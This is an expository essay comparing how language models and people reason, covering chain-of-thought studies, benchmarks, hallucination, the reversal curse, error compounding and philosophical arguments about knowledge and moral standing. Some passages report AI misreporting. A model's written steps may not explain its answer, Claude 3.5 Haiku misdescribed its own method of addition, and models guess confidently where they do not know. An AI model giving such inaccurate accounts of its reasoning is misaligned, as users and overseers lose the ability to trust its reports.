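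Attention doesn't remove the limit, because it can carry a result from an earlier position in the text to a higher layer, but never back to the first layer. Writing the result as a token does bring it back to the first layer, so once the model has written "25", it can use all its layers for the next step. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) point out in *State over Tokens* that each pass can do only a limited amount of work, but later passes can build on what earlier ones wrote. Theorists have proved that this lets certain idealised transformers solve problems they can't solve in one pass.

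Levy and colleagues compare the model to someone in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was when they came in. In each interval, they can read the board and add one word. They could still solve a long problem, as long as they wrote down whatever they would need later.

People also find that writing helps. Few can multiply two four-digit numbers in their heads, but many can on paper. Levy and colleagues point out that paper supplements a person's memory, whereas for a model the text is the only thing that carries information from one pass to the next. (The stored keys and values save time, but the model could recalculate them from the text.)

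### Response times and tokens

If written-out reasoning resembles human thought, problems that take people longer should make models write more. Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues tested this in a study published in PNAS in November 2025. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they gave people and reasoning models seven types of problem, and measured people's response times and the number of tokens in the models' chains of thought. Arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens. The ARC challenge took the most of both. In it, the solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out how one grid in each pair becomes the other, and applies the same change to a new grid.

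*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) compares the time people took on problems with the number of tokens DeepSeek-R1 used. Within a type of problem, the correlation averaged 0.57, which corresponds to about a third of the variation. Across types it was 0.97, but that figure comes from only seven points, and arithmetic would be easier than ARC for many systems.

The match is evidence of a similarity, because nobody trained these models to take longer where people do. But it doesn't show that the procedures are the same, since identical procedures would produce a match, but different ones could too. One critic compared birds with cars, arguing that two systems can behave alike without sharing a mechanism. De Varda and colleagues replied that the match is at the level of rational problem-solving, not of the algorithm, so they don't claim strong equivalence.

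Other critics doubted that the number of tokens measures effort at all. Ivan Vankov and colleagues found that telling a model to put in more effort hardly changed its accuracy on five of six tasks, and that models wrote long chains of reasoning even for 2 + 2. They suggested that the models had learned how much to write for each type of question.

Hu and Wang tested two open models from OpenAI at low, medium and high effort settings, on six of the seven types of problem. Within tasks, the correlation with human times ranged from 0.24 to 0.91. Across tasks, it was about 0.89 at each setting. They concluded that the match between models and people is fixed during training and doesn't depend on the effort setting.

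However, the setting barely changed how much the models wrote, and almost not at all for arithmetic. Hu and Wang say that an unchanged correlation is weak evidence when the length barely changes. Their statistical test was also inconclusive, favouring "no change" by only a little over two to one. So we still don't know whether the correlation would hold if a model thought for much longer or shorter than usual.

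Their results for arithmetic are more informative. They compared easier and harder versions of sums, such as ones with and without carrying, and the models wrote more for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. Some of the extra length could come from copying out the question, because a sum with three numbers takes more tokens than a sum with two. But carrying doesn't make a question longer. It slowed people down when the sums were in digits but had no clear effect when they were in words, and the larger model showed the same pattern. That is hard to explain if models just learn a standard length for each type of question.

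The match also seems to depend on how a model learned to reason. Smaller models trained to imitate a reasoning model's chains of thought still wrote at length, but their average correlation with human times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated. The original models had learned by trying problems and receiving rewards for correct answers, which perhaps taught them to put more effort into problems that needed it. Imitation may mainly teach a model to write text that looks like reasoning.

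A 2026 analysis compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem and found a difference that such correlations miss. On ARC-style puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted longer than their failed ones, whereas the models' successful attempts were shorter than their failed ones. The estimates for everyday causal judgements were in the same direction. On problems about relations between things, separate analyses of people and models found that successful attempts were longer for both, but a joint analysis still found a difference between the two groups.

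People who fail a puzzle may often have given up early, while a model that is stuck may just keep writing. The models' failed chains of thought contained more hedging on the ARC-style puzzles, and more repetition on the problems about relations, than successful chains of similar length. People and models do differ in when they stop, but this may arise from the different consequences of continuing. A person has other things to do, whereas a model loses nothing by writing more unless its training penalises length. Developers could change that penalty without changing how the model solves a problem.

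### Gathering evidence and using it

Comparing total effort can't show which parts of a process are alike. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) designed a game that separates gathering evidence from drawing a conclusion. There are four buttons, and each press shows red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. After two to 15 presses, the player has to say which button is biased.

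Bayes' rule gives the correct conclusion at every point. Each button starts with a 25% chance of being the biased one. If button A shows red, its chance rises to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 3 × 0.5), or 37.5%. If it shows red again, the chance rises to about 52%. A perfect player would find the biased button in 67.8% of games. The human players, most of whom played 100 games, averaged about 61%, and the best model did about as well.

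Guiomar and colleagues could then work out how much each player lost by choosing uninformative buttons and how much by misreading the results. On average, extended reasoning cut the models' losses from misreading results by 10.9 percentage points, but their losses from poor button choices by only three. Several models that reasoned at length matched or beat people at drawing conclusions from the evidence they had. Every model was worse than people at choosing what evidence to gather, although in one case the gap could have been due to chance.

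The researchers also fitted a model of behaviour with adjustable settings for memory, strategy and bias. Extended reasoning moved the language models closer to people on these settings, particularly for drawing conclusions. One language model's internal vectors tracked the quantities that the fitted model predicted. This is better evidence of a shared procedure than a match in total time, because it compares how beliefs change from press to press. But several mechanisms could produce similar changes in belief, and the researchers describe their explanations as behavioural.

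### Whether the written steps do the work they describe

Levy and colleagues argue that the tokens in a chain of thought are a state the model uses to continue its calculation, not an explanation of how it got its answer, even though they often read like one. Such a state doesn't have to describe the calculation that produced it.

They illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. To get the next number, you multiply the first number by the last, the second by the second-last, and so on, then add up the products. For 42, this is 14 + 5 + 4 + 5 + 14. A program that calculates each number from the earlier ones needs 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 to get 42, but that list doesn't explain how the program got 42, because it leaves out the multiplications and additions.

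The steps might not even mean what they seem to mean. A program could add 10 to every number it writes down and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. Its list would begin 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, which looks wrong but works just as well. Levy and colleagues suggest that when a model writes "I need to reconsider this approach", the words might likewise be a code for something else.

Experiments show that a model's written steps do not always explain its answer. Models sometimes leave out factors that influenced their answer, or ignore details in what they have written. Kaya Stechly, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues trained models on chains of thought with invalid or irrelevant steps and found that the models could still give accurate answers, and sometimes did better than models trained on valid steps. They also found that a chain's logical validity could have little to do with whether the answer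 was correct.

These are good reasons not to treat a chain of thought as a transcript. But models trained on invalid steps show only that tokens can help regardless of their literal meaning, not that this is usual. When a model writes that two large pizzas have 32 slices and two small ones have 16, then gives a total of 48, the simplest explanation is that it used those two numbers to get the total. One can test this by changing the 32 to 30 and checking whether the total becomes 46. If a problem needs more steps than one pass allows, the model has to store some intermediate results in the text in some form.

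People's accounts of their own reasoning are often unreliable too. In an experiment from the 1970s, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured those on the right, but none of them mentioned position when asked for their reasons. Their explanations, like Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59, came after the answer and played no part in producing it.

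A chain of thought comes before the answer and helps to produce it, so it is more like a pupil's working on paper. A pupil may also find the answer some other way and write down steps mainly because the teacher expects them. However, the pupil can keep a number in mind without writing it down, so even honest working may be missing something that the next step needs. A model can carry from one pass to the next only what can be recovered from the text. Its working therefore contains all the intermediate information it uses later, although a reader may not be able to identify it.

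## Whether the model's way of thinking gives worse results

A model can work on a problem differently from a person and still get the right answer just as often. The claim that models do worse combines three things that researchers can measure separately: which problems models solve, what mistakes they make, and how much training they need.

A bad result can have causes other than next-word prediction. The leading chatbots are all pretrained on prediction, so if one makes a mistake that another doesn't, the cause is probably something else about the model, its post-training or the test. Prediction is more likely to be the cause if every model makes the mistake, or if the mistake follows from the way they all work.

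### What models can solve

The best evidence that models don't do worse comes from mathematics in autumn 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about how regularly prime numbers occur. If each whole number *x* above 1 had a 1/ln(*x*) chance of being prime, you would expect about 78,627 primes below a million. There are actually 78,498, so the estimate is off by 129. The hypothesis implies that this error is never much larger than the square root of the number you count up to, which is 1,000 in this case.

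On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check step by step. Volunteers ran it through several independent checking programs and certified it as correct the next day in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports a separate check of all 175,187 files that found no errors.

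The proof was a joint effort. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, credits Alpöge with "judicious and patient prompting" of an unreleased model. A computer science result from the same week is better evidence of what a model can do by itself. Suppose an electricity company wants to connect a set of towns with as little cable as possible. The network that uses the least cable is called a minimum spanning tree. For decades, computer scientists had looked for a way to find it in linear time, meaning that doubling the number of possible links only doubles the work. They had a linear-time method that relied on random choices, and a non-random method that came extremely close to linear time.

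On 23 November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a non-random method that runs in linear time. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The three checked the work and made it simpler and clearer.

Anthropic and OpenAI also each released a model's proof that day of a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in the 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. There are quick ways to calculate the determinant of a large grid, and the conjecture is that there are none for the permanent.

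These results overturn some confident predictions. Häggström recalls that in September 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might one day solve the Riemann hypothesis. Days before the proof, the central estimate for a solution on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050. The results also count against the idea that a model can only stitch together sequences like those in its training text, since nobody had written these proofs before. Aaronson (2026) makes this point in the title of *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

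They don't show what next-word prediction could have done without post-training. During post-training, developers reward models for solving problems with checkable answers, which are common in mathematics. But critics who say that language models reason badly are usually talking about the finished chatbots, which have had that training too.

Three benchmarks show how fast models have improved. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests models on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's.

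| Benchmark | Best score at launch | Best score in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 98% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | under 1% (March 2026) | 79% |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted set-up | – | 100% |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% |

The FrontierMath score comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the launch figure from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The 79% is for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in another post. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the same model scored 100% on the adapted set-up.

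The gap of almost 30 points between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores reflects a fault in the test. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted set-up also preserves its earlier reasoning, compressed when the game gets long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official set-up. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. A model has no memory of its reasoning apart from the text, so it loses that reasoning when the text is removed between moves. People remember their earlier thoughts as they play, so the adapted set-up is the fairer comparison in this respect.

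People are still ahead on the Remote Labor Index. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 41.3% for the best model, so its work fell short of the professional's on nearly 59% of the projects. A model able to help prove the Riemann hypothesis might therefore still do a worse job than a freelancer. But prediction doesn't seem to set the limit, because scores vary widely between models and have risen quickly. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21% in the same table, and the score was 2.5% about a year earlier.

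Models are also worse at explaining what they find. In October OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once, including a proof of a conjecture that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on for many years. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, as saying that the paper was impossible to read without help from AI. The Riemann proof is even harder to read. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide to it with the help of three AI systems, and the guide still assumes thirteen steps without proof. Mathematicians are now checking a rival 900-page proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI, which would be a far shorter proof of the same theorem if it is correct.

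### Uneven abilities

In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics yet struggle to plan a wedding. This seems backwards to most people, since many more people can plan a wedding than can follow a proof in number theory.

Training may explain this unevenness. A program can check a proof in Lean, so a model can try a problem thousands of times and learn from every success. Developers can't train a model this way to plan seating, because no program can check whether a plan will keep relatives from arguing. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the model impressive but expects recent models to do best where answers can be verified and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. The Remote Labor Index fits this view. If the view is right, the unevenness comes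 mainly from what developers can reward, and better ways of judging open-ended work would reduce it.

Some of the unevenness in models' performance comes from next-word prediction. For example, GPT-4 had trouble with a simple cipher when the answer was an unlikely sentence. This problem is a fault of the method, because it was predicted from the training objective and appeared in several models, though it shrank when models learned to reason at length.

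### Guessing

Chatbots are notorious for making things up. If this were an unavoidable result of predicting the next word, they should all do it about equally often.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, asks them factual questions and measures their hallucination rate. Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, this is the share it answers wrongly instead of declining to answer. The figures come from the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and its October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*.

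| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

A high rate of wrong guesses doesn't mean that a model answers few questions correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra came second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in the share of questions it got right. In an invented example, one model answers 60 questions out of 100 correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, which gives about 24 wrong answers. Another answers only 40 correctly and guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest, which gives two or three. Which model is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

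Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that developers encourage models to guess by how they mark tests. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with a 20% chance of being right is worth 0.2 points on average, and "I don't know" is worth zero. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so it's better to admit ignorance. Students also guess more when wrong answers don't lose points.

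Kalai and colleagues also trace some of the errors to pretraining. A model that has seen a person's birthday at most once can't work it out from a pattern, but a sentence that begins "Her birthday is" almost always continues with a date, so prediction does create a tendency to guess. The range from 4% to 59% shows that developers can largely remove this tendency or leave it in place. A high rate is therefore mostly a fault of the particular model. The range is also hard to reconcile with the "forced confidence" that Quattrociocchi and colleagues attribute to language models in general.

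### Facts that only work in one direction

The reversal curse is more plausibly a fault of the method. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented facts, such as that someone called Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When the training sentences put the name first, the models could correctly answer what Hawthorne had composed, but when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, they were no more likely to give Hawthorne's name than a random one. GPT-4 had a similar problem with real people. It was right 79% of the time when asked to name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but only 33% of the time when given the parent and asked to name the celebrity.

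This happens because training on a sentence that starts with "Hawthorne" and ends with "*Abyssal Melodies*" adjusts the weights to make the title more likely after the name, but does not train the model to produce the name after the title. People have a milder version of this problem. Most can recite the alphabet easily but have trouble saying it backwards.

The curse never applied to facts in the conversation. If a user's message says who composed the piece, the model can use attention to link the two in either direction. Changes to training can also reduce the curse. In 2024 Olga Golovneva and colleagues trained models on ordinary text together with reversed copies that kept names intact, and the models did much better on reversed questions. A current chatbot can often search the web for the answer. Any model that learns only by predicting text from left to right still gets a one-way training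 signal, but this is not a problem for facts that appear in both orders in the training data.

### Comparisons on the same tasks

Newer models' fit to people's answers has risen far more slowly than their scores on tests of mathematics and programming. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, even the best models matched people's answers less closely than people matched each other's. The gap was about as large on experiments with pictures (an R² of 0.58, against 0.95 between people) as on text, and larger on videos (0.43 against 0.92).

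This gap doesn't measure mistakes, because many of the questions have no right answer, such as who is to blame when several people contributed to an accident. A model that assigns blame differently from the average person isn't necessarily wrong. The models also gave nearly the same answer every time, whereas people disagreed. That makes a model a poor substitute for a group of people, which is a problem for a researcher who wants to predict their behaviour but not for someone who wants a proof.

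A storytelling experiment by Ilinykh and colleagues, described by Lappin, comes closer to testing quality. People and five models wrote stories for the same sequences of film images. The researchers scored each story on five measures of coherence, such as whether characters persist from one sentence to the next, and averaged the results. With short instructions, people scored 0.50 and the best models scored 0.45. With longer instructions that drew attention to each image, people scored 0.48 and the best model, GPT-4o, scored 0.46.

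People scored slightly higher in both cases, and GPT-4o is now an old model. The average also depends on which measures it includes. With the short instructions, models did better than people at tying characters to the pictures, perhaps because people felt freer to invent.

Lappin also reports that the human stories were less predictable. By one model's estimate, their average surprisal was about 3.8 bits per token, compared with between 1.6 and 2.1 for the models' stories. Lappin thinks this may support the intuition that human writing is more original. However, a perfect next-word predictor that sampled each token from its predicted probabilities, without adjusting the temperature, would produce text that was on average as surprising as the human text it had learned from. Post-training and sampling settings are therefore more likely causes of bland stories than prediction itself.

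### Do small errors add up?

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, has argued that there's a problem with producing text one token at a time, however good the model is. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course. Then the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is right all the way through is:

$$P(\text{all correct})=(1-e)^n$$

If *e*, the chance of an error at each token, is 1%, the chance that a 500-token answer is correct is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7%. At 1,000 tokens it is about 0.004%. LeCun concluded in 2023 that the problem couldn't be fixed without a major redesign.

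The formula is correct if its assumptions are. One is that errors are independent, so that a mistake is equally likely at every token, whatever happened before. Real errors probably cluster, because a model that misunderstands a question will get many tokens wrong, while one that understands it may get none wrong. For example, the average error rate would still be 1% per token if 5% of 500-token answers contained 100 errors each and the other 95% were entirely correct.

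LeCun's formula also assumes that a model never recovers from an error. Suppose that errors are independent after all, but that the model writes its 500 tokens in 50 steps of ten and a program checks each step. The probability that a step is right is 0.99 to the power of 10, or about 90%. If the check catches every mistake and the model rewrites each failed step until it passes, it will need about 553 tokens on average to produce 500 correct ones, about 11% more than if it made no errors. With a single check at the end, it would need about 76,000.

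Models now finish tasks that would be impossible if LeCun's formula applied to them. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely on its own, took 11 days to complete a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages, and mathematicians had been working for years on a version that a computer could check.

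Before Alpöge's proof, someone at Anthropic asked Claude to tackle the Riemann hypothesis. Claude didn't prove it, but made progress on a related question, how many of the points that the hypothesis describes lie where they should. The work took about 31 million tokens of output and around 60 copies of the model. Even at one error per million tokens, the chance of writing that much without a mistake would be about 3 in 100 trillion. Claude did make mistakes, and when all 650 ideas from its first round failed, it discarded them and tried others. Anthropic then had the result checked by its own mathematicians and in Lean.

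The argument is much stronger where nothing catches the errors. Aaronson notes that, as of 20 November, nobody had needed to retract any of the AI results that came with a Lean certificate, but several without one had been retracted. Such outside checking is another reason to expect models to do better at proofs than at weddings. A model can also check its own work in a chain of thought, but it may repeat the misunderstanding that led to the mistake. This weakness isn't specific to predicting words, because a person who made one uncorrected slip in every hundred steps couldn't finish a long proof either.

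### What learning costs

People's clearest advantage is that they need much less language to learn from. The larger DeepSeek model was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which is at least 330,000 times the number of words a child has heard by age 12, though a token is often less than a word.

Some of that text is unnecessary for learning a language. In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition that started in 2023, researchers train models on no more than 100 million words. In the first year, the best entries scored higher on the competition's tests than models trained on trillions of words. The tests mostly covered grammar and basic understanding, such as whether a model gives "the cats sleep" a higher probability than "the cats sleeps". So a network can learn a good deal of grammar from about as many words as a child hears. So far, no model trained on 100 million words can do research in mathematics,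 but some people who have heard only a few times that many words can.

A common reply is that children don't start from nothing, because evolution has already trained their brains over hundreds of millions of years. This is partly right, but evolution could pass on only what fits in the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each one of four possible kinds, so it holds at most about 6 billion bits. The larger DeepSeek model has 1.6 trillion weights. Even at four bits per weight, that is about a thousand times as much information. So evolution can't have given children anything like a trained model's store of facts. It may well have given them a much better way of learning, but that would still be an advantage of the human method.

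Another reply is that children learn from more than words. LeCun estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models had been trained on as text. But children who are blind from birth learn to talk and reason without visual data. They still learn from touch, sound and their own movements, so comparing them with models trained only on text is a little unfair to the models. Still, the amount of sensory data probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

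Developers train a model once and can then run any number of copies, whereas every child has to start again. Spread over a million copies, 33 trillion training tokens come to 33 million each, fewer than the 100 million words a 12-year-old has encountered. That is an efficient use of data, but it doesn't make the model a quick learner. The model would still struggle with a subject that people have written little about.

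Models learn much faster within a task. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It summarised the rules of each unfamiliar game in its own shorthand and used them to plan its moves. This required learning from very little experience and deciding what to try next. Every model that Guiomar and colleagues tested in the four-button game was worse than people at choosing what evidence to gather. Given Astra's results, that weakness may have been specific to those models rather than caused by next-word prediction.

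A model's weights don't change while it plays a game, so unless its notes are saved, it has to work out the same game again next time. A person who spends an afternoon on a puzzle game usually remembers the rules the following week, and a freelancer who has worked for a client for a year knows what that client likes. Developers can store notes for a model or train it further, but people learn from experience all the time, without anyone having to decide what they should keep.

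## Whether a different way of thinking can be worse in itself

Even if a model were right as often as a person on every kind of question, someone could still say that its thinking was worse. For example, a pupil can get full marks on a mathematics test by copying the right answers, without doing good mathematics.

Suppose two mechanics each find the fault in 95 engines out of 100. One listens to the engine and works out which part could be making the noise. The other listens, and the name of a part just comes to mind. A driver who only wants the car repaired has no reason to prefer either mechanic. If the second mechanic's thinking is worse, it must be for some reason other than accuracy. Perhaps the second mechanic doesn't really know what is wrong, or doesn't understand it. Some people would also say that a machine matters less if it has a different kind of mind.

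### Being right without knowing why

The argument from knowledge goes like this:

1. Knowing something is better than merely being right about it.
2. To know something, a thinker has to grasp a reason for believing it.
3. Language models give right answers without grasping reasons for them.
4. Therefore models' right answers are worth less than people's knowledge.

The philosopher Laurence BonJour supported the second premise in 1980 with a story about a clairvoyant man called Norman, retold in *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor 2026). Norman's hunches are always right, but he has no evidence for or against his having this power. One day he gets a hunch that the US president is in New York, and he believes it. BonJour thinks he shouldn't. If Norman believes he is clairvoyant, he has no reason to. If he doesn't, then as far as he can tell he has no way of knowing where the president is,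 and he should treat the thought as a stray hunch.

Reliabilists reject the second premise. In 1979 Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't know the process is reliable. David Armstrong had compared such beliefs to the readings of a good thermometer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) points out that if justification also required people to believe their method was reliable, too few of their beliefs would be justified, because they don't constantly monitor their own eyesight and memory. The belief about reliability would presumably need another belief to support it, and so on.

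Goldman agreed that Norman doesn't seem to know where the president is, but thought this impression was misleading. On his account, which Nagel (2012) discusses in *Knowledge and Reliability*, people judge a belief by comparing the way someone formed it with familiar good and bad ways of forming beliefs. Clairvoyance doesn't resemble any of the good ones, so people think poorly of it even in a story where it works. If Goldman is right, people would also tend to distrust a language model's method because it is unfamiliar, however reliable it was.

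Nagel doubts that unfamiliarity alone explains the reaction, since an unfamiliar case could just as well leave people with no opinion. She looks instead at what the person does with the thought once it arrives. In a similar story by Keith Lehrer, a surgeon puts a device in the brain of a man called Truetemp without telling him. The device gives him accurate thoughts about the temperature. They puzzle him slightly, but he accepts them without ever checking a thermometer. Nagel argues that accepting puzzling thoughts without checking them is an unreliable habit, even if these ones come from a good source, so the story doesn't clearly describe a reliable thinker. A chatbot is perhaps a little like Truetemp when it gives the first answer it generates, and less like him when it checks that answer in its chain of thought.

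Norman may also be ignoring evidence. Goldman pointed out that a man with clairvoyant powers would surely have noticed by now that his odd hunches kept turning out to be true. Beddor tests this idea by imagining Norman as a baby in his crib who senses by clairvoyance that his father is in the kitchen. The baby has had no time to notice anything, and Beddor is inclined to say that his belief is justified. If so, simply lacking a reason is no fault, and the adult goes wrong by disregarding what his own experience suggests. A tested model differs from both the adult and the baby, because its developers and users have a record of how often it is right.

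The second premise would also rule out much human knowledge, since most people recognise a friend's face without being able to say which features they went by. The third premise is disputed for the same reasons as the claim that models can't infer, since both depend on what it takes to grasp a reason.

Reliabilists have a serious problem of their own in deciding how to describe the process that produces a belief. Beddor asks why we should credit a belief about a dog outside the window to "vision" and not to "vision of an animate creature in good light on a Tuesday afternoon". The same problem arises for language models. OpenAI's o1 was much better at decoding a simple cipher when the message was an ordinary sentence than when it was an unusual one. Whether its method was reliable depends on whether we describe it as "decoding the cipher" or "decoding ordinary sentences".

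Someone who understands why a method works can often tell when it will fail. A person who understands the cipher knows that the letters shift in the same way however strange the sentence is. If Norman's clairvoyance failed on Tuesdays, he would have no way to predict it. This is a good reason to want understanding, but the advantage is one of accuracy, and a test that included the cases where the method fails would reveal it.

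### What understanding adds

A reliabilist can accept that models know things and still think they lack something better:

1. Understanding why something is so is worth more than merely knowing that it is so.
2. Only a thinker who reasons as people do can understand.
3. Language models don't reason as people do.
4. Therefore a model could know as much as a person and still lack something of value.

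The first premise is plausible. Grimm (2011), in *The Value of Understanding*, discusses a homeowner who learns from a reliable fire chief that faulty wiring burned down their house. The owner knows the cause, but doesn't understand why the house burned down unless they see how faulty wiring could start a fire. Pupils can likewise learn that force equals mass times acceleration but fail the exam questions that require them to use it. Anyone who trusts the computer check of the Riemann hypothesis but can't follow the proof is in much the same position.

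Philosophers disagree about why understanding is worth more, and their answers have different implications for the second premise. Linda Zagzebski argues that understanding is transparent, meaning that nobody can understand something without understanding that they do. This would count against Claude 3.5 Haiku, which described its own method of addition wrongly. But it would also count against people, who once felt sure they understood how black bile caused melancholy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), psychologists have found that people often think they understand how a helicopter takes off, or how pedals drive a bicycle, and turn out to be quite wrong.

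Duncan Pritchard answers that understanding is always an achievement. A visitor to Chicago who asks a local for directions to the Sears Tower ends up knowing where it is, but most of the credit belongs to the local. In his view, understanding takes significant ability or effort of one's own. Carter and Gordon disagree in *On Pritchard, Objectual Understanding and the Value Problem*. It takes no great ability, for instance, to understand that a tumble dryer isn't working because nobody has plugged it in.

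A critic of language models might use Pritchard's idea to argue that the credit for a model's answers belongs to the people who wrote its training text. That is fair when the model repeats a textbook explanation, but much less so when it proves something nobody had proved before. Credit also seems separable from understanding. Grimm mentions Plato's story of Socrates leading a slave boy through a geometric proof, step by step. The boy comes to understand the proof, even though Socrates probably deserves most of the credit.

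Grimm suggests that a mind that understands reflects the world more deeply, because it grasps how a change in one thing would change another. A pupil who understands Newton's law can work out that if you double the weight of a trolley and push just as hard, it will speed up half as fast. This grasp is also useful because it helps people predict and control what happens.

Several other philosophers describe understanding in terms of what it enables someone to do. Catherine Elgin and Henk de Regt hold that people who understand something can apply what they know to new cases and draw new inferences from it. Alison Hills adds that they can work with the relation between a reason and a conclusion, rather than just accept it from someone else. Strevens argues in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* (2024) that grasping a property mostly consists of being able to recognise instances of it.

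None of these abilities obviously requires a human way of reasoning. You could test whether the second mechanic understands engines by bringing in an unfamiliar engine, asking what would happen if the fuel pump were weaker, or pointing out a mistake to see whether the mechanic can correct it. If the mechanic fails, the two were never equally good, and the original 95 out of 100 came from too narrow a test. If the mechanic passes, it is hard to say what understanding is missing.

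In 1981 Ned Block described an imaginary machine that could pass every such test and still seem to understand nothing. It holds intelligent conversations by looking up each reply in a giant table of all possible exchanges. It could explain engines, transfer its "knowledge" to new ones and correct its mistakes in the same way. So a way of reaching the right answer can be worse in itself. This one seems worse because the machine never works anything out, since whoever filled in the table had already done all the thinking. A person who memorised the whole table would understand just as little, so the fault has nothing to do with being unlike a person.

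Millière and Buckner note that language models memorise some passages but also produce text that was not in their training data, and that their capacity to memorise is limited. There are also too many possible texts for a model to memorise. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of just 20 tokens. Most of them are gibberish, but a table of even a tiny fraction would be far too big to build.

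The small network that learned clock arithmetic began to get unfamiliar sums right once it had learned to rotate around a circle, which is not how anyone learns to add at school. On any account that ties understanding to abilities, the network came to understand addition better by adopting a less human method.

### Whether a different kind of mind matters less

The argument about moral standing is short:

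1. A being's moral standing depends on whether it thinks as people do.
2. Language models don't think as people do.
3. Therefore they matter less than people.

Even if this argument worked, it wouldn't show that models think badly, because moral standing and ability are separate. A pocket calculator has no moral standing, yet it multiplies perfectly and a newborn baby can't.

A being has moral standing if it counts in its own right, so that people can wrong it. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose that two beings have the same moral standing if they function in the same way, have the same conscious experience, and differ only in the material that runs their minds. They argue that denying this would be similar to racism, because whether a mind runs on silicon or carbon matters no more in itself than skin colour does.

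The principle rules out dismissing a model just because it runs on chips. Bostrom and Yudkowsky say that it does not imply that any computer is conscious. It also covers only beings that function alike, so it does not directly apply to one that reasons by a different procedure. To judge such a being, we need a view about what gives a being its standing.

A common view is that the capacity to feel gives a being moral standing. It is wrong to hurt a mouse without a strong reason, although a mouse can't follow a syllogism. On this view, a model that could suffer would have some standing however it reasoned, and proving theorems would not give standing to a model that felt nothing. Many people think self-awareness and the ability to respond to reasons give human adults a higher standing than mice. Thinking matters on that view, but a being might respond to reasons in a different way from humans.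 Bostrom and Yudkowsky leave open whether a being that could respond to reasons but felt nothing would have any standing.

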